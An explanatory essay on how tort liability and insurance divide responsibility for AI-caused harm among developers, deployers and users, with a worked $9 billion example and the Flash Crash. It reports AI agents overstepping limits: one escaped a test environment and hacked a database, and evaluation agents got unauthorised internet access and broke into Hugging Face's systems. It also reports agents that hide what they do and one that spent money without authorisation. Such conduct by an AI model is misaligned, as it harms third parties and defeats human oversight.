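# Holding One Party Responsible for a Catastrophe That Many Caused: Liability, Insurance and Advanced AI

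## What must be shown before someone has to pay for a harm?

Tort law governs when one private party has to pay another for harm other than a breach of contract. It covers car crashes, medical errors, trespass and injuries from defective products. An injured person (the plaintiff) sues whoever they hold responsible (the defendant) and usually receives money if the claim succeeds. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case, so the details vary by state.

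Lawyers and economists now argue over how these rules, and the insurance behind them, should handle a catastrophe involving advanced AI, such as one that causes billions of dollars in losses or thousands of deaths. Many disasters have several contributors, meaning people or organisations whose acts or omissions helped bring about the harm, whether or not they were careless. But proposals often describe a single company that causes the disaster and then pays for it. The ordinary rules of a civil claim already treat who caused the harm, who was at fault and who pays as separate questions, and the distinction matters a good deal when there are several contributors.

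### Negligence

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a driver looks at a phone instead of the road and hits a cyclist. (The Congressional Research Service's 2023 *Introduction to Tort Law* has a similar example.) To win a negligence claim, the cyclist has to prove five things.

The driver must have owed the cyclist a duty of care. This is easy to show on the road, since motorists owe reasonable care to the people around them. It is fairly easy to show for AI companies too. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract.

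The driver must also have breached the duty, by taking less care than a reasonable person would. When the defendant is a company, courts look at expert opinion, safety statutes and the customs of the industry. They typically treat obeying the regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care.

There must also be damage of a kind that the law recognises. Injury to a person's body or property qualifies. Courts are much warier of purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, and of emotional injury on its own. This limit could matter a lot for AI. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has no claim under existing negligence doctrine against the developer or anyone else.

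The remaining two elements are factual cause and legal cause. A factual cause is an act that helped produce the harm, and the usual test is whether the harm would have happened without it. If the cyclist would have fallen on a patch of ice anyway, the driver's phone use was not a factual cause. This test is unreliable when several causes were each enough to produce the harm. A legal cause, which American lawyers also call a proximate cause, is a factual cause whose connection to the harm is close and foreseeable enough for the law to impose liability.

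Much of the uncertainty about AI liability concerns legal cause, because the person who does the damage with a model may be a criminal whom the developer has never met. Courts now tend to treat such misuse as an intervening cause, which frees the maker from liability, if the maker could not have foreseen it. AI companies have acknowledged that serious misuse is possible, which makes it harder for them to argue that it was unforeseeable. Still, van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a pliable idea, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even where the misuse was foreseeable.

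Canada's requirements are similar to those in the United States. In a passage quoted on the UBC Wiki, the Supreme Court of Canada requires a duty, a breach, damage, and a causal link "in fact and in law".

A plaintiff must prove every element to win. A company therefore owes nothing in negligence if its carelessness, however extreme, made no difference to what happened, or if it caused enormous harm despite taking reasonable care. The plaintiff may also be unable to get the evidence. For example, if a thief uses an AI model to get someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was.

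### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to show a breach, so a defendant can be liable without having been careless. The plaintiff still has to show damage and both kinds of cause. Weil gives two examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*. If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, or rubble from someone's dynamite blasting hits you, the neighbour or the blaster has to pay, however careful they were.

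The rule for abnormally dangerous activities covers keeping tigers and using dynamite. To decide whether it covers another activity, courts consider how large the risk is, how much reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Building the most capable AI models might qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks could be unusually large. But judges are slow to add new activities, and they typically don't apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object once the maker no longer has it.

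The other prominent kind of strict liability is for defective products. The plaintiff has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective at the time of sale, and that the defect was both the factual and the legal cause of the injury. Several branches of products liability are closer to negligence than the label "strict" suggests, and the mix varies by state. Whether an AI model is a product is an open question. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Even if a court did call models products, there would be gaps, because there is no sale when a developer uses a model only internally or when a thief copies it.

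The choice between negligence and strict liability matters especially when more than one organisation has handled the model. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that supplies a model to a university, which carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If strict liability applied without exception, the developer would be liable along with the university. Under negligence, it would be liable only if it had reason to distrust the university's competence. Ramakrishnan thinks that no court would make the developer pay, and that none should, because developers who had to pay in such cases would stop supplying models for useful work.

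Weil favours strict liability, arguing that neither the company selling an AI service nor the customer buying it has much financial reason to worry about harm to third parties unless somebody has to pay for it. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says he would apply strict liability only to firms in the chain whose own step was abnormally dangerous, and judge the rest by negligence. Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by letting the jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour is egregiously flawed. The two positions are closer than the terms "strict liability" and "negligence" suggest, but they still differ on whether a developer should be liable for a disaster it caused despite taking every reasonable precaution.

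### Damages and insurance

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss. Someone whose property suffered $3,000 of damage would receive $3,000, plus an amount for any injuries, such as pain, that have no market price. In egregious cases a court may add punitive damages. The total can far exceed what a company owns. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay in full for the harm it can cause.

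The defendant's insurer often provides the money. Under liability insurance, an insurer pays what the policyholder legally owes to someone else, up to a limit. The insurer usually has to defend the policyholder in court as well, and the American cases in Open Casebook's *Liability Insurance* generally give it the right to run that defence. First-party insurance, such as health insurance or fire cover on a warehouse, covers the policyholder's own losses and pays without proof that anyone else was liable. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, stresses that the two overlap. A company's liability insurer routinely pays for injuries that the victim's health insurer already covers, and this duplication costs money. Geistfeld argues that a broad rule of strict liability for AI would add so much duplication that potential victims could end up worse off, unless the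 gain in safety outweighed the extra cost.

### Three meanings of "the single responsible party"

When people call one company responsible for a disaster, they may mean that it alone caused the disaster, that it alone was at fault, or that it alone pays.

A plaintiff has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that this act was the only cause, which is almost never true of a large accident. The acts of a dozen people may meet the test at once. In a road accident, for example, an injured cyclist's decision to ride to work that morning can meet it too.

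Saying that someone was the only one at fault is a more modest claim, and often true. It means that the others who contributed to the harm all took reasonable care. The cyclist did nothing wrong, and helped cause the crash only in the sense that it could not have happened without a cyclist there.

The only party who pays for a harm need not have caused it or been at fault. If a delivery driver on company business carelessly hits someone, the law makes the employer liable for the driver's negligence, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised the driver impeccably. The employer's insurer may pay on its behalf.

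A legal scheme can, for practical reasons, make one party pay for all of a harm without finding that it was the sole cause or the only one to blame. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have defended strict products liability partly by arguing that a business can often bear or insure against a loss better than an injured customer can. Under joint and several liability, a victim may collect full compensation from one of several liable parties, which can then claim from the others. A channelling rule goes further and directs all claims for a type of accident to one named party, even if others contributed.

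People arguing about AI can easily confuse these meanings. Someone can want developers to pay for AI catastrophes without believing that developers alone cause them. Evidence that a customer was careless does not by itself refute a rule that makes the developer pay, though it may be a good reason to think the rule unfair or to worry that customers will take less care.

### Who takes part when an AI system does harm

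Three roles recur. The developer is the company that trains an AI model or controls its release. The deployer is the organisation that builds the model into a service or runs it for some purpose. The user is the person or firm that instructs the running system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft was the deployer, OpenAI was the developer, and whoever typed the question was the user. Two companies in these positions can agree by contract how to share the cost of a malfunction.

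A company that runs its own model on its own premises can also be developer, deployer and user at once. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI model that recently escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database, which is about as close as real events have come to this case. In other cases, one firm trains a model, a second trains it further for a special task, and a third sells the result. Asked about such a chain, Weil said the victim could potentially sue all three.

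Many parties besides the developer can contribute to a harm. Training a large model takes data, much of it from the internet, and computing power that developers generally rent from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, whose machines run on chips from a handful of manufacturers. Attackers may use deceptive inputs to get past a model's safeguards, or steal its weights (the numbers that make up the model). If the developer has published the weights, anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor the model or switch it off. Victims sometimes contribute too. In one of the scenarios that Nguyen and colleagues wrote for an experiment, criminals clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to stage a fake kidnapping, and her husband believes it without checking. A victim's own fault can reduce the compensation or, under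 some rules, eliminate it.

The AI system is not on the list. It is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay. People still blame it. In the same experiment, with 199 Americans acting as jurors, 36% put some of the fault on the system when they had the option. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally bear any fault. Some of the blame then moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the system, depending on how one counts.

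### The $9 billion case

The discussion from here on uses an invented case. A developer's model has a flaw. When the model gets stuck on a task, it occasionally writes code that copies itself from machine to machine and ruins the equipment it reaches. A deployer runs the model as an agent, a system that carries out long strings of actions by itself. The developer's terms require a check on everything the agent sends out through the deployer's service, but the deployer leaves the check off. A user also gives the agent a second internet connection, which the deployer's rules forbid and the check would not have covered.

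One night the agent gets stuck and sends the destructive code out by both routes at once. Either copy alone would have wrecked the same machines in the same way. The code ruins $9 billion worth of equipment, all of it owned by businesses that had no dealings with the developer, the deployer or the user, and that did nothing careless themselves.

| Model has the flaw | Deployer omits the check | User gives extra access | Loss |
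|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | $9 billion (what happened) |
| Yes | Yes | No | $9 billion |
| Yes | No | Yes | $9 billion |
| Yes | No | No | None |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | None |

This harm is indivisible, meaning that nobody can separate it into a part the deployer caused and a part the user caused. The deployer and the user each broke a rule. Whether the developer was careless remains open, because even thorough testing might have missed a flaw that appears so rarely.

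## Why do liability and insurance proposals look for one responsible party?

Three parties contributed to the $9 billion loss, yet a typical proposal for AI liability would start with what the developer should pay. One reason is that the standard economic argument for liability assumes only one party can reduce the risk. When that is true, making that party pay works very well.

### The model with one injurer

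Economists mostly judge a liability rule by how it changes behaviour before any accident happens. The simplest model in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) has an injurer whose care affects the risk and a victim whose care does not. The injurer spends x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm H. The expected cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

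x + p(x)H

The best level of care is the x that minimizes this sum. The table uses an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) in which H is 100, say $100 million. The last two columns show the injurer's expected total spending on care and damages.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Injurer's cost, strict liability | Injurer's cost, negligence |
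|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm. Going from moderate to high care costs another 3 but prevents only 2 more. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would mean fewer accidents.

An injurer who never has to pay for accidents will take no care, because care costs money and brings the injurer no benefit. Under strict liability, the injurer pays 100 whenever an accident happens. The injurer's expected costs then equal society's at every level of care, so self-interest leads the injurer to choose moderate care. Negligence leads to the same choice if courts set the standard of reasonable care at the moderate level. An injurer who meets that standard spends 3 on care and owes no damages, compared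 with expected damages of 15 for taking no care.

Under strict liability, though, courts only have to observe the harm, while under negligence they also have to work out the best level of care and how much care the injurer took. Some precautions, such as how often a driver looked in the mirror, are nearly impossible to check afterwards. Negligence also leads a careful injurer to do too much of an activity, because the injurer pays only 3 of the 13 it costs society.

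All of this assumes that the injurer can afford to pay and that nobody else can affect the risk. Shavell later drops the second assumption. If victims can also take precautions, full compensation gives them no reason to do so, which is an argument for denying compensation to careless victims. When there are several injurers, how courts divide damages among them affects how careful each one is.

### The cheapest cost avoider

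The model takes the injurer's identity as given. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that causation can't settle who that is, because every accident needs both an injurer and a victim. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, describes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 answer, which was that the law should treat whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply as its only legal cause, as long as avoiding it would have cost less than the harm. Economists call this party the cheapest cost avoider, or least-cost avoider. Calabresi and Hirschoff drew on the idea in 1972 in a test for strict liability, which they thought better than the Learned Hand test. Under the Hand test, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution costing less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

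Much of the tendency to look for one responsible party probably comes from Calabresi's approach, which calls a party the "cause" of an accident because a comparison of costs has shown that it should pay. Readers can easily forget this and take the label to mean that the party brought about the accident by itself.

The idea also assumes, as Shavell says in a footnote, that either party could have prevented the accident alone by taking one fixed precaution. That isn't true in the $9 billion case. Suppose the developer could have found and fixed the flaw for $50 million, the deployer could have turned on the check for $10,000, and the user could have done without the second connection for $10,000. Either copy of the code was enough to ruin the machines, so neither $10,000 precaution would have prevented any of the loss by itself. Only the developer could have prevented the loss alone, so a court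 looking for a single cheapest avoider would pick the developer. But the cheapest way to prevent the loss was for the deployer and the user both to follow the rules, for $20,000 in total.

A good reply is that the developer's fix to the model would protect everyone who uses it. If more than 2,500 deployments ran the same risk, spending $50 million once would be cheaper than spending $20,000 on each of them.

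### Suing and insuring one party

Lawsuits are also simpler with one defendant. Each extra defendant brings more lawyers and another dispute about what that defendant did, so a plaintiff has little reason to sue anyone else if one defendant is liable for all the harm and can afford to pay. Ben-Shahar lists the burden of extra defendants among the drawbacks of making every possible wrongdoer pay in proportion to the chance that it caused the harm. Another is that courts would have to estimate that chance precisely for each defendant.

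Insurance also needs a particular firm to insure. An insurer that covers a developer can inspect its testing, raise its premium or refuse to cover it. The insurer usually has no contract with the developer's customers, so it has much less influence over them. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants legislatures to require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, goes further and, following the example of nuclear power, would make developers the only parties liable for certain AI catastrophes. Trout argues, in part, that this would reduce litigation and insurers' total exposure, allowing them to offer more cover.

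### The argument that developers can prevent harm most cheaply

Weil applies the one-injurer model to AI to argue that developers should pay, since they put other people at risk without bearing that risk themselves. Climate change poses the same problem, but there economists usually prefer a tax, because emissions are easy to measure and it is very hard to trace a particular flood to a particular ton of carbon dioxide. With AI, nobody can say how much risk a given decision at a lab adds, but Weil expects the harms to be fairly concentrated and traceable.

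"Traceable" can mean traceable to more than one party, and Weil's own wording mentions deployers as well as developers. Everything in the $9 billion case is traceable to one or more of three parties.

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence because it spares courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field, and because it covers harm from decisions that courts tend not to examine in negligence cases. When an SUV hits someone, Weil points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed such a large car or needed to make the trip. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether it was reasonable to train a poorly understood AI model at all. Weil adds that nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so a developer that follows the industry's best practices may still be doing too little.

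Weil argues that developers also have the expertise and inside knowledge to find better precautions. This is persuasive as a comparison between developers and regulators. But a developer can know far more about its model than a government agency does and still know less than a hospital or a bank about what the model is doing there.

Trout cites work by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz and by Price and Cohen which found that developers, rather than deployers or users, tend to be the least-cost avoiders. It also found that the operator matters less as the system becomes more autonomous, or as the developer's knowledge increasingly exceeds the operator's. Autonomy plausibly has this effect because an operator who approves each step can stop a bad one, while one who sets a goal in the evening and returns in the morning can't.

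The evidence for a rule covering catastrophes is limited. These are theoretical analyses of costs and benefits, and they don't measure what precautions cost each party. They also deal with smaller losses, and Price and Cohen write specifically about medical AI. Trout holds that the conclusion is even clearer for catastrophes, but bases this on argument and the nuclear precedent. The researchers also worry that heavier liability for developers could slow innovation or the adoption of safer technology, though they are unsure by how much.

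*Deviant Machines* (2026) applies an idea from criminology to incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. The idea is that whoever controls the offender, the target or the setting has a duty to prevent the offence. In most of the cases, the paper gives the developer the main responsibility for prevention because it could control the system. The organisation running the system shared that responsibility in some cases and held it in others, because it controlled safeguards such as isolation from the internet and live monitoring. These judgements about who should have acted do not settle who should pay.

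It is harder to argue that the developer should pay when a user deliberately misuses a model. Under the approach in *Operational Agency* (2026), the developer may not be liable for a user's malicious act if the user intentionally bypassed robust and reasonable safeguards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes much broader protection for developers. Those that joined its scheme would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, though not from liability under statutes such as consumer protection law.

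*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes considering both a party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to put things right afterwards. Resources often favour suing the developer even where ability to prevent the harm does not. In the $9 billion case, the user could easily have left out the extra connection, but few users could pay $9 billion.

Weil accepts that some contributions are too indirect for tort liability. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese labs learn from them and catch up, OpenAI rushes out a product in response, and that product causes harm. Weil thinks it isn't plausible to hold Meta liable, even though its decision contributed to the harm.

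### Does liability law assume one culprit?

The introductory model of liability law has a single wrongdoer, but the law also has rules for harms with more than one, including joint and several liability and contribution. Economists have studied such cases for decades. Ben-Shahar's survey, for example, discusses two separately lit fires that merge and destroy a field.

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that legal and public debate about AI harms tends to hold either the user fully responsible, because the AI is only a tool, or the company that built it, because the AI's output is a product. Tort law already has ways to divide responsibility between them. Yao thinks the debate has neglected these because it lacks a principled way to break down a long interaction between a person and an AI agent.

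Yao's two-way split is a plausible description of the debate but a bit too sweeping. Yao supports it with one article, from 2016, and there are clear exceptions. Weil has said that a victim could sue every firm in a chain. Anthropic, in a letter to California lawmakers that Weil quotes, accepted that a developer with inadequate safety measures should "share liability" for a catastrophe that someone downstream partly caused.

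Yao's own method is to check the log of what the user and the agent did for where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would consider holding the developer, the deployer or the maker of the agent's tools liable if the agent could commit money without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If the man had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts, he would bear some of the fault.

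But Yao also has a category for agents that abandon the user's goal and pursue one of their own, and in that category only the developer is liable. If a court put the $9 billion case there, the deployer would not be liable, which would be odd because it had left off a check it was required to use.

### Who people blame after an accident

The public often blames someone quite different from the party an economist would hold responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

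Operators made the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant much worse by shutting off backup pumps. They did this because they misread the situation, and the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in a critical tank. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

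In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in Volvo safety features were off while Uber's software was driving. They also cited the driver's failure to brake in time.

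Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is, and the article is about public blame rather than court judgments. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, the press blamed the computer, and the resulting lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Still, some of the mock jurors whom Nguyen and colleagues studied did something similar to Elish's pattern, shifting blame from the AI system to the user.

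In the $9 billion case, the user is the most likely to attract this kind of blame because they broke a clear rule by adding the second connection, even though the loss would have been the same without that connection.

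## What kinds of catastrophe have many contributors?

When many people contribute to a disaster, nobody may be held responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. An outcome can be plainly wrong even though no individual's part seems enough to make them responsible for all of it.

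Many people contributed to the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. The sinking killed 193 people. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, found that the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The boatswain had been near the doors but didn't think that closing them was his job. The officer who should have checked the doors left without making sure they were closed. The captain had no indicator light to warn him, and managers ashore had dismissed captains' requests for one. Prosecutors charged the ferry's operator with manslaughter, but in 1990 the judge directed an acquittal because the evidence against any one senior person was too weak and he would not add their failures together.

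Thompson preferred to ask, for each person separately, whether their act or omission helped bring about the outcome and whether they had an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion. He was sceptical of the excuse that someone else would have done the same anyway. He rejected the two obvious answers, blaming whoever was in charge and blaming the group as a whole.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that software has the same problem, because teams write programs together and often build on other companies' code. Porter, Ryan and colleagues, in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), think that AI makes the problem worse. They distinguish being a cause of an event from role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. The boatswain on the *Herald*, for example, was evidently unclear about his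 duties. Porter and colleagues want people to define such duties as clearly as possible.

When many people in one organisation contribute to a catastrophe, their number hinders a lawsuit less than it hinders a moral judgement, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness. A lawsuit is harder when the contributors belong to different organisations.

### How the causes combine

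Harms with many contributors differ in structure, and the structure affects what each contributor can say in its own defence.

| Pattern | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of failures | A's failure leads to B's, and B's leads to the harm | A crewman leaves the doors open, an officer doesn't check, and the ferry sails |
| Each cause necessary | The harm happens only if A and B both act | One firm stores fuel in a shed, and another makes sparks beside it |
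| Each cause sufficient | A or B alone would have done all the harm, and both act | Two separately lit fires merge and destroy a field |
| Unknown source | Either A or B did it, and nobody can tell which | Two hunters fire, and one pellet hits a walker |
| Threshold | Each addition is harmless alone, but the total passes a limit | A hundred factories discharge waste into a river |
| Reaction | A responds to B and B responds to A, each in its usual way | Traders sell because other traders are selling |

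In a chain of failures, people near the start can say that a later check should have caught the problem, and people near the end can say that they inherited it. It is also unclear where the chain begins. An investigator could trace the *Herald* disaster back to the sleeping crewman, to the managers who refused to fit a light, or to whoever designed the ferry without one.

When each cause is necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented all of the harm. This makes it easy to show that a contributor mattered but hard to say how much. If two companies were each necessary to a $9 billion loss, each made a $9 billion difference, and the two differences add up to twice the loss. Causation alone gives no reason to divide the loss equally rather than in some other way.

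When each cause is sufficient, the same arithmetic attributes zero harm to each contributor, because the harm would have happened without that contributor. This is true of the deployer and the user in the invented $9 billion case. The flaw in the developer's model, however, was necessary to that loss, so one accident can combine two of the patterns.

When the source of a harm is unknown, the problem is one of evidence. Only one of the hunters hit the walker, but no one can prove which. Making both pay means charging someone who didn't cause the injury, while making neither pay leaves the walker with the medical bills. This could become a common problem with AI if several companies' models can all produce the same attack and no one can tell from the attack which model produced it.

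When harm occurs only above a threshold, whether any one contributor is necessary for it depends on how many others there are. Suppose the fish in a river die once the river holds more than 60 units of waste, and each of 100 factories adds one unit. If any one factory stopped, the fish would still die, because the other 99 would add more than enough waste. With only 61 factories, each would be necessary, because the fish would survive if any one stopped. A factory may be unable to tell which situation it is in. Small harms from AI that accumulate slowly could work the same way.

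The pattern in which actors react to one another is probably the hardest to untangle. Each actor may be following a rule that normally works well, so none may be at fault. To measure one actor's contribution, an investigator has to work out how differently all the others would have behaved without it. Groups of interacting AI agents might fail in this way. The best-documented case of this pattern so far comes from the stock market.

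### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staff of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

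They traced the crash to a large sale in a nervous market. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that set the pace of selling at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

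High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers and built up about 3,300 contracts. These firms rarely hold much for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They were also trading heavily with one another, which raised the volume, and the fund company's program responded to higher volume by selling faster. The E-Mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

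Few other buyers remained by then. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The official report compares this to a game of hot potato. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise, even though the fund company's program kept selling for several more minutes.

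The selling had already spread to individual shares. Other traders had been buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had systems that paused when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check for errors. With so few real offers, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, and most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m.

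Almost every step in this account was ordinary. It is normal to sell shares or futures to reduce risk, and to pause a trading system when prices look wrong. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, compared high-frequency traders' behaviour that day with the previous three days and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The fund company's choice of program is the easiest step to criticise, but no regulator charged the company with breaking a rule. CME Group, which runs the exchange, defended the sale as legitimate and pointed out that it made up less than 9% of the volume while it was under way.

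Nearly five years later, in April 2015, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. According to the CFTC, which brought a parallel civil case, his program had put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market for over two hours before the steepest fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

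Sarao's guilty plea didn't establish that he caused the crash, because spoofing is a crime whether or not the market falls. The charges covered several years, and no similar crash followed on the other days. This shows that his orders weren't enough to cause a crash by themselves, though they may have helped to thin out a fragile market on May 6. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), who also reconstructed the day from detailed market data, thought it highly unlikely that spoofing caused the crash and attributed it to the large sale and the prevailing market conditions. Sarao was perhaps one of the less important contributors, even though he is the person most clearly at fault.

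### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Several AI incidents in 2026 also had more than one contributor, although none was a catastrophe. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the agents' developer, deployer and user. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind it has found and attributes it mainly to a research model it had never released.

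OpenAI had several chances to stop. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, set out its decisions from its own disclosures:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team notices internet access that the rules did not allow, and does not shut the agents down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
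| July 5–7 | A second alert reveals a serious compromise inside OpenAI, which makes partial fixes and resumes the work |
| July 10–13 | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI confirms that its models were involved |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the research models in stages, and finds the last one still running on July 29 |

Other parties had smaller roles. Hugging Face had a weakness in its system for processing uploaded datasets, which it has since fixed. An unidentified third party had put online an outside testing system that was involved in the events, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used a freely available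 model instead and still finished in hours what would normally take days, so the filters probably added little to the harm.

The source of the attack on Hugging Face was unknown at first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but said it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If it had not, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

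The known harm was limited. The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Recorded Future, a security company, reports in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues add that at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI have since come to light.

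People disagree about how to describe the cause. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, made the incident the subject of its first *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* and noted that no human directed the individual steps. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that came together in this case: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel accepts that people overlooked basic security practices, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing.

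Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues likewise argue that investigators who start from the model's behaviour rather than managers' decisions risk helping OpenAI defend itself. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents.

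The two accounts are more compatible than the argument suggests. Each of Bengio's three conditions looks like a necessary cause, and OpenAI contributed to all of them, since it trained the models and built the environment in which they ran. An event can have many causes without involving many organisations. The panel explains why the agents behaved as they did, while the dated decisions are relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care once it had warnings. The critics have the better evidence on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but nearly all of it comes from a few documents, and the outside researchers who investigated did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

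Responsibility would be harder to assign if a customer had been running the agents. Eastland notes in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that both the developer and the user shape how a model behaves, and that few precedents settle which of them pays. Senators debated the question at a hearing in September (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

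### The UK AI Security Institute's test

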